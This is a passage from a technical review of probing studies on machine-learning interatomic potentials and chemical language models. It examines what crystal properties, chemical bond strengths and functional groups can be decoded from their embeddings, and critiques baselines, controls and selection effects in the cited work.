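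When Stepurko and Laulainen gave the probe all nine numbers per channel (the full tensor), it classified crystal systems with a macro-F1 of 0.897. They then randomly rotated each of 1,000 test crystals, recomputed the embeddings and applied the same probe. Its macro-F1 on these crystals fell from 0.902 to 0.408, below the composition baseline. The probe had been using the orientation in which the Materials Project stores its structures. An untrained UMA-S showed a similar drop, from 0.85 to 0.32, so the shortcut does not depend on UMA-S's training.

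Replacing each directional quantity with its length fixes this, because rotation does not change length. With these features, the score on the same crystals fell only from 0.834 to 0.813. The UMA-S results for crystal system in the table use these features.

Orientation might also explain why the untrained ORB-v3 beats the trained one on crystal system in the table, by 0.681 to 0.622. The untrained network gets its best score from its edge features before any message passing. ORB-v3 computes these features from the lengths and directions of the edges, and the directions depend on how the crystal is oriented. Stepurko and Laulainen found that rotating the crystals barely changed the trained network's score, but they report no such test for the untrained one. Without that test, we can't tell whether training discarded information about symmetry or only made the network less sensitive to orientation.

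### Related crystals, shuffled labels and other databases

The Materials Project contains many closely related entries, such as several structures with the same formula. After a random split, the training set may include crystals closely related to a test crystal, and the probe can reuse their values. Stepurko and Laulainen repeated the tests keeping all crystals with the same formula on one side of the split, and then all crystals with the same set of elements. No score fell by more than 0.04. However, both splits can still put crystals with the same structure but different elements, such as sodium chloride and potassium chloride, on opposite sides, so the results give little evidence of how the probes would handle a new type of structure.

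In the permuted-label control, Stepurko and Laulainen shuffled the property values among the crystals and retrained the probes. R² fell to about zero and macro-F1 to chance level. No probe could have done better, since the shuffled test values are unrelated to the test crystals. This control can expose a fault in the procedure, but it does not show how much the probe itself computes rather than reads from the potential's features.

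When predicting band gap from ORB-v3's embedding, a linear probe scores 0.77, tree-based models 0.89 and a small neural network 0.92. Averaging the band gaps of the ten nearest training crystals in the embedding scores 0.84. The embedding thus places crystals with similar band gaps near one another, but no single direction captures the gap well.

Stepurko and Laulainen also tested the probes on crystals with no known counterpart in the Materials Project, taken from two other DFT databases, JARVIS-DFT and OQMD. Compared with probes retrained on each new database, the original probes had an R² that was at most 0.07 lower for formation energy and 0.08 to 0.17 lower for band gap. Their macro-F1 for crystal system was 0.26 to 0.41 lower. On crystals that the databases share, differences in the reference labels explain little of the loss. The probes had apparently learned signs of symmetry that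 work much less well outside the Materials Project's mix of crystals.

For energy above hull, R² on JARVIS-DFT was −1.1, which is worse than always guessing the average. But JARVIS-DFT and the Materials Project barely agree on this property. Among the crystals they share, the median is 1.78 eV per atom in JARVIS-DFT and 0.015 in the Materials Project. A poor score on a second database may therefore reflect a difference between the databases rather than a fault in the model, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

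### The order in which properties become readable

The best layer for a probe depends on the property. Probes for formation energy, density, bulk modulus and magnetic-moment density all reach an R² of at least 0.82 before message passing begins. In ORB-v3, the first round of message passing raises R² for formation energy by 0.11, and it then levels off. R² for density peaks after that round and falls by about 0.04 by the last layer. For band gap, R² rises more slowly, by 0.20 in ORB-v3 and 0.14 in UMA-S between the initial embedding and a peak deeper in the network. ORB-v3's initial embedding of an atom encodes only its element, while that of UMA-S also includes information about its neighbours, so the two starting points are not equivalent.

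Stepurko and Laulainen describe this as an ordering by physical scale. Density and stiffness depend mainly on which atoms are present and how tightly they are packed, while a band gap depends on electrons in a larger region. The untrained networks' scores stay nearly flat from one round of message passing to the next, so the architecture alone does not explain the pattern for band gap. The pattern also held when the probes were retrained five times.

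They decline to call the ordering causal because each extra layer both brings in information from more distant atoms and applies another round of non-linear processing. A property might become readable only in later layers because it depends on distant atoms or because it is a complicated function of nearby ones. One way to separate these explanations would be to train networks with the same number of layers but different cut-off distances for linking atoms.

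Energy above hull fits the account poorly. It peaks in the last layers, but in ORB-v3 the first round of message passing provides 0.30 of the total gain of 0.31. The property also depends on competing phases, which are not in the network's input.

### Subtracting composition before probing

A composition baseline compares two separate predictors. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, instead subtracts composition from the embedding and probes what is left. Most of the tests use QM9, a dataset of small organic molecules. Let X be a table with one row of embedding numbers per molecule, and let Z hold six numbers per molecule: the fractions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, and the standardised number of atoms. Ordinary linear regression predicts X from Z, and the prediction is subtracted:

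β = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX

X_res = X − Zβ

Steier fits β on the training molecules only and then trains a linear probe on the residual X_res.

This removes the part of each embedding number that is a weighted sum of the six composition numbers. The residual keeps information about which atoms are bonded and how the molecule is arranged in space, but it also keeps any non-linear dependence on composition. Suppose one embedding number is c², where c is the fraction of carbon and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best linear prediction is c − 1/6, which leaves a residual of (c − ½)² − 1/12. This residual is uncorrelated with c, but the exact distance of c from ½ can still be calculated from it.

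A flexible probe can exploit such remnants. Steier tested this with average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear probe on the residual scored an R² of about zero, as it should, but boosted decision trees, the kind of probe Stepurko and Laulainen use, scored between 0.68 and 0.95. Steier therefore recommends linear probes after this kind of subtraction. The result does not undermine Stepurko and Laulainen's main comparison, because they did not subtract anything before fitting their trees.

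The same problem affects one of Steier's own conclusions. For the ANI-2x potential, a linear probe on the residual predicts the HOMO–LUMO gap, the molecular counterpart of the band gap, with an R² of 0.33. A neural-network probe reaches 0.78, which Steier takes as a sign of rich, non-linearly encoded geometric information. But the six composition numbers already explain 0.39 of the variance linearly, so a probe that recovered none of that part could reach at most 0.61, and at least some of the 0.78 must come from composition.

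Steier also compared isomers, molecules with the same formula but different structures. A classifier used the difference between two isomers' embeddings to predict which molecule has the larger gap, and it was right for 66.5 to 94.6 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Since both molecules have the same Z, the subtracted terms cancel, and the raw embeddings would give the same differences. The test is good evidence that the embeddings contain structural information, but it can't show that the subtraction removed composition.

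The residual scores depend heavily on what the network was trained to predict. The PaiNN architecture scored 0.53 for the gap when Steier trained it on gaps and 0.31 when he trained it on energies. MACE scored 0.44 and about 0.1, but its energy-trained embeddings were poor overall and predicted the gap less well than the six composition numbers even before subtraction. A MACE potential trained on a large and varied set of crystals reached 0.36 without any gap labels. Training on energies can therefore make electronic properties readable, but how readable depends heavily on the data.

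### Whether agreement between models is evidence

If different networks arrive at the same internal description of matter, one explanation is that they have found real concepts. Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, tested seven potentials for such agreement. Embeddings from different models can't be compared number by number, because they differ in length and each model has its own coordinates. Li and Walsh chose 100 atoms from the dataset as anchors and described every other atom by its similarity to them:

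z = [cos(e, a₁), cos(e, a₂), …, cos(e, a₁₀₀)]

Here e is the atom's embedding, each a is an anchor's embedding in the same model, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. The anchors are the same atoms in every model, so the lists z can be compared across models.

In these coordinates, all seven models group chemically similar elements together, such as the halogens. An untrained network showed no such grouping in the plots, so it does not come from the atomic numbers in the input alone. Li and Walsh also measured how well one model's whole set of points fits another's after rotation, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Three versions of MACE scored above 0.86 with one another.

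Agreement was weaker among nearest neighbours. For each atom, Li and Walsh listed the nearest neighbours in two models and divided the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours on the two lists combined. The average was below 0.38 for every pair of models, so on average at most about 55 percent of the neighbours on each list were shared. The average was close to zero between the ORB models and the equivariant ones.

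Kakar, in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, describes the result as different models independently learning the same chemical patterns. But the three MACE versions share an architecture and a training set and differ mainly in size. All the models also receive the atomic numbers. Stepurko and Laulainen measured how much this matters by subtracting each element's average embedding from the embeddings of its atoms. Near the input, a standard measure of similarity between ORB-v3 and UMA-S fell from 0.862 to 0.004. In the last layers it fell from 0.617 to 0.358, so element identity can't explain all of the agreement there.

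Chorna and colleagues are more sceptical. For four universal potentials, they tried to reconstruct each model's embeddings from another's with a linear map. The average error was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 means that nothing was recovered. It fell to 0.37 when they fitted a separate map for each small neighbourhood. Squaring these errors gives the unexplained share of the variance, so a single linear map recovers a little over half of the variance and the local maps recover roughly 86 percent. These results are compatible with those of Li and Walsh, who emphasise the part that the models share, whereas Chorna and colleagues emphasise the rest.

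The shared part could reflect an error of DFT as easily as a fact about crystals, because the models learn from DFT calculations that rely on similar approximations, and often from the same datasets. Chorna and colleagues compared two MACE models trained on datasets that differ only in the approximation for exchange and correlation. The embeddings differed about as much as those of MACE models trained on quite different collections of structures, so an embedding evidently reflects the method of calculation as well as the material.

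Agreement between models on a named property is more convincing when composition can't explain the property. Stepurko and Laulainen fitted a linear map from UMA-S's embeddings to ORB-v3's, then applied linear probes trained on ORB-v3 to the mapped embeddings. All nine scores stayed within 0.05 of the originals. The score for band gap was 0.72, barely above the composition baseline of 0.70, so two models that shared only their knowledge of the elements might have done nearly as well. The score for energy above hull was 0.88, against a composition baseline of 0.30, so the models must share information about structure.

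To examine structure directly, Li and Walsh compared two forms of titanium dioxide, which have the same composition but different atomic arrangements. For each model, they took the difference between the two forms' embeddings and measured how well its direction matched that of the same difference in the largest MACE model. A perfect match would score 1, and the other six models scored between 0.14 and 0.47. They suggest that averaging over atoms smooths away the local distortions that distinguish such forms.

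## Chemical bonds inside interatomic potentials

A chemical bond joins particular atoms, so an embedding averaged over a whole crystal is a poor place to look for one. Researchers instead examine the numbers that an interatomic potential computes for single atoms and for pairs of atoms. They also need a reference that lists which atoms are bonded and how strongly. Chemists have no single reference because a bond, unlike a crystal's density, is not an *observable*, meaning a quantity that quantum mechanics defines and an experiment could in principle measure. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this in *A critical assessment of bonding descriptors for predicting materials properties* (2026), but they still computed bonding data for about 13,000 crystals because the concept has proved so helpful.

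### Disagreement about where the bonds are

The ambiguity rarely matters for organic molecules, which chemists can usually draw as atoms joined by lines, but it matters much more for crystals that contain metals. *In the age of big data and AI* (Al-Fahdi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a family of compounds named after ThCr₂Si₂. These crystals contain layers of a transition metal and an element such as silicon or phosphorus, with larger metal atoms between the layers, and they have several kinds of bonding. Bonds between the transition-metal atoms affect magnetism, and chemists have linked superconductivity in some of these compounds to the absence of bonds between neighbouring layers.

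Geometric algorithms infer bonds from the distances and angles between atoms, often using tabulated atomic radii. In an earlier benchmark, all but one of these algorithms missed the metal–metal bonds in several compounds of the family. Al-Fahdi and colleagues also tested a criterion based on electron orbitals, and it found the metal–metal bonds. This criterion counts two atoms as bonded if their bond is at least 10 percent as strong as the strongest bond in the crystal.

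The orbital criterion failed on the bonds between layers. In LaRu₂P₂, phosphorus atoms in neighbouring layers are about 3.0 Å apart, and chemists put the threshold for a bond at about 2.8 Å. Under pressure the layers move closer together, and at 2.1 GPa the material stops superconducting, which researchers attribute to the formation of phosphorus–phosphorus bonds. When Al-Fahdi and colleagues simulated the compression, a geometric algorithm called CrystalNN placed the start of bonding near 2.8 Å, as expected, but the orbital criterion classified the atoms as bonded at every volume, even in the uncompressed crystal.

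The orbital calculation did show the expected change. As the phosphorus atoms approached each other, electron states that weaken the bond rose in energy and emptied. The error came from the 10 percent cut-off, which Al-Fahdi and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. Disagreeing with the cut-off would lower a learned feature's F1 score against such yes-or-no labels, so a continuous measure of bond strength is a better reference.

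### Two measures of a bond

Al-Fahdi and colleagues use two continuous measures of bonding. *ICOHP*, the integrated crystal orbital Hamilton population, measures bond strength as an energy. *ICOBI*, the integrated crystal orbital bond index, measures bond order, which chemists draw as single, double or triple lines. ICOBI is close to 1 for a single covalent bond and close to 0 for a purely ionic contact.

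Both start from a DFT calculation, which produces electron states that extend over the whole crystal. The program LOBSTER rewrites these states as combinations of orbitals centred on individual atoms. The band-structure energy, which is the combined energy of the occupied states, then splits into contributions from single atoms and from pairs of atoms. ICOHP is the contribution from a pair. A negative value means the interaction lowers the energy and holds the atoms together.

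The simplest model of a hydrogen molecule shows the idea. Each atom has one orbital of energy α, and an interaction β, which is negative, couples the two orbitals. If we ignore their overlap, they combine into a bonding state of energy α + β and an antibonding state of energy α − β. The molecule's two electrons occupy the bonding state, so the total is

2(α + β) = 2α + 2β.

The atoms contribute 2α to the total energy and the pair contributes 2β, and the bond order is 1. Two helium atoms have four electrons, which fill both states. Their total energy is 2(α + β) + 2(α − β) = 4α, so the pair contributes nothing, and the bond order is 0.

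In a real crystal the split depends on the choice of orbitals. Al-Fahdi and colleagues point out that the occupied states ψ can be mixed with one another,

ψ̃ₙ = Σ Uₘₙψₘ, summed over m,

where U is any unitary matrix (a generalised rotation). This leaves every observable unchanged, but local orbitals built from the mixed states can divide the electrons differently among atoms and bonds. LOBSTER avoids this freedom by using a fixed set of atomic orbitals, but that set is a choice too. *ML-COHP* (2026) mentions another database, MattKeyBond, with ICOHP values for 36,000 Materials Project crystals from a different kind of orbital. Testing the same learned feature against both databases would show how much of a match depends on LOBSTER's orbitals.

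Al-Fahdi and colleagues argue that, without a uniquely correct definition, chemists should judge a measure of bonding by its usefulness. ICOHP does well on this test. *A Quantum-Chemical Bonding Database for Solid-State Materials* (2023) cites earlier work that linked it to force constants, which describe how stiffly two atoms resist a change in their distance. From 1,264 values, Al-Fahdi and colleagues derived a formula for the largest force constant in a material:

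k = 1.77 − 4.25 · s/d

The strength of the strongest bond, s, divided by its length, d, has a correlation of −0.91 with the force constant. Stronger bonds have more negative values of s.

### Bond strength in Allegro and MACE

Most potentials calculate an energy for each atom and add these up. Allegro first calculates an *edge energy* for each pair of neighbouring atoms, then sums the edge energies around each atom. An edge energy also depends on the other atoms nearby. Al-Fahdi and colleagues extracted edge energies from a pretrained Allegro model for 5,849,142 pairs of atoms up to 6 Å apart in 5,978 non-metallic crystals. The edge energies had a correlation of 0.82 with ICOHP and −0.82 with ICOBI. The second correlation is negative because stronger bonds have lower energies but higher bond orders.

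This test has two advantages over the search for meaningful units in MEGNet. The researchers chose a single number, the edge energy, in advance, so picking the best of many candidates can't have inflated its score. We also know the model uses it, because the edge energies add up to the prediction. Neither advantage shows that the edge energy represents a bond.

Al-Fahdi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the embeddings. On Allegro's 1,024-dimensional pair embeddings, the probes reached an R² of 0.99 for ICOHP and 0.98 for ICOBI. MACE has embeddings only for atoms, so its probes predicted each atom's electric charge and the sums of that atom's ICOHP and ICOBI values. They reached an R² of 0.97 for charge and 0.95 for each sum. No chemical formula appeared in both the training and test data.

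Some of this information is prominent in MACE's atom embeddings even without a probe. *Principal component analysis* finds the directions along which embeddings vary most, without using any labels. The first direction accounts for 24 percent of the variance and correlates with charge at −0.79. The second accounts for 13 percent and correlates with summed ICOHP at 0.72. But an atom's charge depends heavily on its element, since oxygen is nearly always negative in these crystals and sodium positive. A direction that mainly separates elements would therefore also correlate with charge.

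### What elements and distances could explain

Allegro receives the elements of both atoms and the distance between them as input, and bond strength depends strongly on all three. But neither the paper nor its supplement includes a random-weight control or a baseline that predicts ICOHP from the element pair and distance alone.

They compare edge energy with distance and find a correlation of only 0.64. From the gap between 0.64 and 0.82, they conclude that the edge energy is more than a transformation of geometric information. That doesn't follow, because correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and a pair's energy falls off along a steep curve. Suppose a pair's energy depends only on distance and shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) with every 0.5 Å. If the pairs lie between 2 and 6 Å apart and their number grows with the square of the distance, as it does when atoms are evenly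 spread, the correlation between energy and distance is 0.68. A correlation of 0.64 is therefore compatible with an energy that distance determines almost completely.

A measure of bond strength that also depends only on distance, but shrinks by the same factor every 0.3 Å, would have a correlation of 0.96 with the energy. Shared dependence on distance can thus produce a correlation well above 0.82. Al-Fahdi and colleagues also report distance correlation, which detects curved relationships, and get 0.82 for ICOHP and 0.68 for distance. This statistic has the same weakness, because it also stays below 1 when an exact relationship is curved.

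Real crystals contain many element pairs, each with its own curve. Chemists have long used such curves in *bond-valence theory*, which estimates the strength of a bond from its length:

s = exp((R₀ − d)/b)

R₀ is a constant for each element pair, and b is usually 0.37 Å. Fitting a curve of this type to ICOHP for every element pair would take little work. If the curves reached an R² of 0.9, the probe's 0.99 would still be a large improvement, because it leaves a tenth as much variance unexplained. If they reached 0.98, they would leave little variance for the trained network to explain.

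The R² of 0.99 also depends on which pairs are in the test. If atoms are spread evenly, about 91 percent of pairs between 2 and 6 Å apart are more than 3 Å apart, and most of these have an ICOHP near zero. Much of the variance then comes from the difference between a few strong bonds and many very weak interactions, which even a crude predictor can tell apart. Scores for bonded pairs only, grouped by element pair, would show whether the embedding distinguishes a strong carbon–oxygen bond from a weaker one of the same length.

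Bond strength might also be easy to decode from an untrained Allegro, as density was from untrained networks in Stepurko and Laulainen's tests. Al-Fahdi and colleagues have shown that bond strength can be decoded from both potentials, but not how much of that is due to training.

A probe can be useful without settling that question. LOBSTER is too slow for the large simulated structures in which bonds are most interesting, such as crystals with defects. *ML-COHP* uses the embeddings of a universal potential to predict ICOHP for these structures. It trains the predictor on disordered structures of metal borides and tests it on ordered crystals and the boundaries between crystal grains, which is harder than testing on a random split.

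### Bond energies in molecules

Researchers had looked for bonds in neural networks for molecules well before these studies. In *Intrinsic Bond Energies from a Diatomics-in-Molecules Neural Network*, Yao, Herr and colleagues (2017) built a network that predicts a molecule's energy as a sum of bond energies. They trained it only on total energies, and the relative strengths it assigned to bonds agreed well with measured trends. The network's design already included bonds, so training only had to determine their energies.

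Hattori, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling*, did not tell the network which atoms are bonded. They trained Allegro on the energies and forces of molecules, after removing the constants that it normally adds for each element. The *cohesive energy*, which is the molecule's energy relative to separate atoms, then had to come entirely from pairs. Allegro computes two edge energies for each pair, ε(i,j) and ε(j,i), which differ because the two atoms have different surroundings. Hattori and colleagues added them,

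D(i,j) = ε(i,j) + ε(j,i),

and compared the result with measured *bond dissociation energies*, the energies needed to break particular bonds. The average values of D put bonds from hydrogen to carbon, nitrogen and oxygen in the right order and agreed well with the measurements. They also separated single, double and triple bonds. Allegro models trained only on inorganic materials gave qualitatively similar results for molecules.

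Part of this agreement follows from arithmetic. Breaking methane into separate atoms takes about 17.2 eV, or 4.3 eV for each of its four carbon–hydrogen bonds, which is close to the roughly 4.5 eV needed to remove one hydrogen atom. A linear regression that gives every type of bond one constant energy would recover average bond energies in the same way, and would have been a useful baseline. But methane also has six pairs of hydrogen atoms, and Allegro could have assigned some of the energy to them. The agreement with measured values suggests that it assigned little energy to pairs without a bond.

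Al-Fahdi and colleagues also cite a study by Kolganov, Klein and Pidko (2026), who recovered acidity and ring aromaticity from the embeddings of potentials. They reported rank correlations, which measure whether two quantities put molecules in the same order, between 0.8 and 0.99. These properties involve groups of atoms, so the distance between two atoms would explain them less easily than it explains bond strength.

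### A division of energy that training did not find

Hattori's co-authors included Shimamura and Nomura, who later tested whether Allegro divides energy in the way that quantum chemistry would. Shimamura and Nomura (2026), in *Diagnosing Latent Energy Decomposition in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials via Interacting Quantum Atoms*, took their reference from the method named in the title. *Interacting Quantum Atoms* (IQA) divides the space in a molecule into one region per atom, with boundaries that follow from the electron density. It then splits the total energy into a part inside each atom and a part for each pair:

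E = Σ E_intra(i) + Σ E_inter(i,j)

Shimamura and Nomura measure the intra-atomic energy relative to an isolated atom. It is usually positive, because bonding distorts an atom, which raises its energy. The pair energies cover all pairs of atoms, bonded or not, and are negative for attraction and positive for repulsion.

Shimamura and Nomura added a second route to the Allegro network that produces an intra-atomic energy for each atom, and kept the original route for pair energies. They trained the modified network on 1,287 structures of four to nine atoms from organic reactions. In the control experiment, they trained it only on total energies and forces. It predicted these about as accurately as an ordinary Allegro, but its intra-atomic energies were wrong by 12.3 eV on average and its pair energies by 4.6 eV.

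Another version also learned from the intra-atomic energies, still without the pair energies. Its intra-atomic error fell to 0.22 eV, with almost no loss of accuracy in the forces. The pair energies improved as well, and had a correlation of 0.93 with the IQA values. One molecule in the paper shows the difference (all values in eV):

| Part of the molecule | IQA | Trained on energies and forces | Also trained on intra-atomic energies |
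|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon atom | 5.7 | −4.9 | 5.6 |
| Carbon atom | 16.9 | −5.0 | 16.3 |
| Oxygen atom | 5.8 | −3.3 | 5.9 |
| Carbon–carbon pair | −6.6 | −0.4 | −6.6 |
| Carbon–nitrogen pair | −13.8 | −0.5 | −12.6 |
| Carbon–nitrogen pair | −19.4 | −0.6 | −17.2 |

Despite the correlation of 0.93, the average error in the pair energies was 2.1 eV. Giving the intra-atomic energies more weight in training made them more accurate but barely changed this figure. Many of the pair energies had the wrong sign because the network rarely predicted positive energies, and so missed repulsion. For pairs of oxygen atoms, the average error was 5.7 eV, nearly all of it from repulsive pairs that the network predicted to be attractive. For carbon and nitrogen, the errors were usually in size rather than sign.

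The extra training also constrains the pair energies indirectly, because subtracting the correct intra-atomic energies from the correct total gives the sum of the pair energies. In a molecule of two atoms, that sum is the only pair energy. A molecule of nine atoms has 36 pairs, and the network still has to divide the sum among them, so the extra training doesn't guarantee the correlation of 0.93. However, Shimamura and Nomura don't report how well element pair and distance alone would predict the IQA values.

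### Why the total does not determine the parts

Al-Fahdi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that Allegro learns about bonding without direct supervision. The pair energies were indeed not training targets, but they don't mention that the model was trained on intra-atomic energies, or that a control without this training failed.

Energies and forces can't settle the division, as a molecule of two atoms shows. Suppose that its total energy is −10. The parts could be 3 for each atom and −16 for the pair, or −1 for each atom and −8 for the pair:

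3 + 3 − 16 = −10

−1 − 1 − 8 = −10

Adding any amount c to each atom's energy and subtracting 2c from the pair's energy leaves the total unchanged, even if c varies with the distance between the atoms. Forces depend only on how the total changes as the atoms move, so they stay the same too. Training on energies and forces therefore can't determine which division the network learns, and the result depends on the network's design and the details of training. IQA resembles the division with positive atoms and a strongly negative pair, while the control in the table resembles the one with slightly negative atoms and a weak pair.

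In the network that Hattori and colleagues trained, atoms have no energy of their own, so the only possible division is 0 + 0 − 10. This removes the ambiguity for two atoms but not for three. In water, the two oxygen–hydrogen pairs and the hydrogen–hydrogen pair could have energies of −5, −5 and 0, or −6, −6 and 2. Allegro can represent either, because each edge energy depends on the surrounding atoms. The edge energies still came out close to measured bond energies. This is a real finding about Allegro, but Hattori and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to other architectures.

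The pretrained Allegro model that Al-Fahdi and colleagues studied also assigns nearly all of the energy to pairs, apart from a constant for each element. Their result is therefore compatible with the failed control, where the energy could go to atoms instead. They also used a different reference, since ICOHP divides the band-structure energy and IQA divides the total energy. Finally, correlation does not depend on scale, so it could be fairly high for the control despite the 4.6 eV error. The control's pair energies in the table are far too small but are in the same order as the IQA values. However, three pairs are too few to establish a correlation, and Shimamura and Nomura do not report the correlation for the control.

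A probe might succeed even where the network divides the energy incorrectly, because the probe learns new weights for the embedding. The control's embeddings could contain everything needed to calculate the IQA energies, and training a probe on them would show whether they do. Existing evidence supports the claims that bond strength can be decoded from potentials and that Allegro's edge energies align with it to some degree. It doesn't support treating an edge energy as a bond energy unless the researcher specifies a particular way of dividing the energy and checks against it.

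### Giving a network the bonds it lacks

Al-Fahdi and colleagues also tested whether giving a network information about bonds improved its predictions. They trained MEGNet, which describes each edge by distance alone, from scratch on several properties of crystals. A modified version also received the ICOHP and ICOBI of each edge and the charge of each atom. Because these inputs require extra parameters, which could improve predictions by themselves, they ran two controls that kept the modified design but replaced the descriptors with zeros or random numbers.

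The table gives the average error over ten splits of the data. The last column gives the number of splits in which the version with real descriptors had a lower error than plain MEGNet, counted from the results in the supplement.

| Property | Plain MEGNet | Zeros | Random numbers | Real descriptors | Splits improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest vibration peak (cm⁻¹) | 36.9 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 6 of 10 |
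| Thermal motion of atoms (log₁₀ Å²) | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 8 of 10 |
| Bulk modulus (log₁₀ GPa) | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.081 | 10 of 10 |
| Shear modulus (log₁₀ GPa) | 0.112 | 0.118 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 10 of 10 |
| Hardness (log₁₀ GPa) | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.142 | 0.122 | 10 of 10 |

The improvement is clearest for the bulk modulus and the shear modulus, which measures resistance to changing shape. For the bulk modulus, the typical error falls from about 24 to about 21 percent. The hardness result adds little independent evidence, because Al-Fahdi and colleagues calculated hardness from the two moduli. For the vibration peak, nearly two-thirds of the average gain comes from one split in which plain MEGNet did unusually badly.

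The controls show that the values of the descriptors matter, not just the extra parameters. They don't show which descriptors matter, because charge, ICOHP and ICOBI were always added together. Replacing one descriptor at a time with random numbers would test this. Other results of a DFT calculation might also help as much as the bonding descriptors do, which could be tested by adding a DFT result unrelated to bonds.

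The elements and positions of the atoms determine the DFT result, from which LOBSTER calculates the bonding descriptors, so a sufficiently flexible network with enough data could learn to calculate them itself. Plain MEGNet had only about 2,500 training crystals for the moduli, and its input contains no angles. With so few examples, it evidently did not learn everything about bonding that would have helped it predict stiffness. Al-Fahdi and colleagues leave open whether a network that receives angles would benefit as much from the descriptors.

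Allegro and MACE were trained on far more data than MEGNet, so the probes' success with them doesn't conflict with MEGNet's shortfall. Researchers could connect the two results by giving MEGNet the ICOHP values that a probe extracts from Allegro instead of those from LOBSTER. If the probe captures the part of bonding that matters for stiffness, MEGNet's errors should fall by about as much as they did with the LOBSTER values. Repeating the experiment with values predicted from element pair and distance alone would provide the comparison that the probing tests lack.

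## Functional groups in chemical language models

Unlike an interatomic potential, which receives the positions of the atoms, a chemical language model receives only a line of text. To represent a functional group, it has to infer from the characters which atoms are joined.

### Molecules as strings

In SMILES, letters stand for atoms, and atoms written next to each other are bonded. Chemists usually leave out hydrogen atoms because software can fill them in. The symbols = and # mark double and triple bonds, parentheses enclose a side branch, and a pair of matching digits marks two atoms that are bonded to each other to close a ring. Lower-case letters mark aromatic atoms. For example, acetic acid is CC(=O)O and benzene is c1ccccc1.

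A string can start at any atom and take the branches in any order, so ethanol can be written as either CCO or OCC. To avoid duplicates, databases use a program that picks one *canonical* spelling for each molecule by a fixed rule.

SMARTS extends SMILES into a language for search patterns. The pattern [OX2H] matches an oxygen atom with two connections, one of them to hydrogen, which describes a hydroxyl group. Software converts the SMILES string into a graph of atoms and bonds and then looks for the pattern in the graph, so it finds the hydroxyl group in both CCO and OCC. Researchers can label millions of molecules this way.

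A model could predict missing characters in a SMILES string by reconstructing the molecular graph or by learning which characters tend to occur together. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) points out that SMILES provides little help, since the model must learn the rules of valence and bonding from sequences of characters.

### Fourteen groups in SMI-TED

Cohen and colleagues studied SMI-TED, an IBM model that compresses a molecule's string into an embedding and rebuilds the string from it. They trained their sparse autoencoder on 5 million molecules from PubChem, a public database of compounds. For each of 14 functional groups, they fitted a separate classifier to every autoencoder feature and every neuron. They used five-fold cross-validation and reported the highest F1.

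The table shows ten of the groups. The last column gives the F1 of a rule that predicts every molecule contains the group, calculated from how common the group is.

| Group | Share of molecules (%) | Best neuron | Best SAE feature | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3 | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.938 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2 | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.677 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6 | 0.654 | 0.838 | 0.567 |
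| Ether | 36.2 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.532 |
| Chlorine on carbon | 21.3 | 0.533 | 0.802 | 0.351 |
| Primary amine | 8.6 | 0.431 | 0.697 | 0.159 |
| Thiol | 0.98 | 0.135 | 0.900 | 0.019 |
| Acetylenic carbon | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.933 | 0.015 |
| Nitrate | 0.10 | 0.056 | 1.000 | 0.002 |
| Cyanamide | 0.09 | 0.030 | 0.667 | 0.002 |

The best SAE feature beats the best neuron for all 14 groups, most clearly for the rare ones. Cohen and colleagues infer that the model has no single neuron dedicated to a rare group and that the autoencoder combines many neurons into a detector.

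However, the method exaggerates the gap. The classifiers give the molecules with a group the same total weight as those without it, no matter how rare the group is. The resulting cut-off allows a small percentage of false positives, which far outnumber the true cases when only one molecule in a thousand has the group. A neuron that detected every nitrate and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of the other molecules would have an F1 of 0.056, the same as the reported value. With a stricter cut-off, the same neuron might score much higher. This affects SAE features less because they are zero for most molecules.

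Selection also inflates the scores, as it did for MEGNet's units. Each reported score is the best of 6,144 features and the best of five folds. The paper doesn't give the number of molecules in this test, but several scores for rare groups equal simple fractions, such as 2/3 for cyanamide and 14/15 for acetylenic carbon, which suggests that each fold contained few positive cases. If the test used 10,000 molecules, as several other tests in the paper did, each fold would contain about two nitrates.

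Suppose a feature fires on each nitrate with probability 0.5 and on an average of one other molecule per fold. Its F1 over many molecules is 0.5. In a single fold with two nitrates, it gets a perfect score about 9 percent of the time, and over five folds it gets at least one perfect score 38 percent of the time. With ten such features, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score in some fold is 99 percent. A best-fold score of 1.000 therefore can't establish that the nitrate feature is good, though it may be. The 5 million training molecules include 5,167 nitrates, which is enough to choose a feature on half of the molecules and measure its F1 reliably on the other half.

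Chance has less effect on the scores for common groups, and among these the features still lead clearly for hydroxyl, ether and chlorine. But the best chlorine feature scores only 0.802, while searching the string for "Cl" would find nearly every chlorine atom.

### Descriptors, toxicity and opioids

Cohen and colleagues also compared the features with 1,613 *descriptors*, numbers that software calculates from a molecule's structure. On average, a descriptor had a rank correlation of at least 0.3 with 6.4 SAE features and with 65.8 neurons. They take this as a sign that the features separate properties better than neurons do.

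Sparsity alone would produce much of this difference. At most 80 of the 6,144 features are active at once, so the average feature is active for no more than 1.3 percent of molecules. A feature that rare can't have a rank correlation above 0.20 with a descriptor that takes a different value for every molecule, because the molecules for which the feature is zero all tie in rank. This limit doesn't apply to descriptors that are themselves zero for most molecules. The strongest match, at 0.89, is with a descriptor that sums a quantity over carbon atoms with one triple and one single bond, which makes the descriptor close to a functional-group detector.

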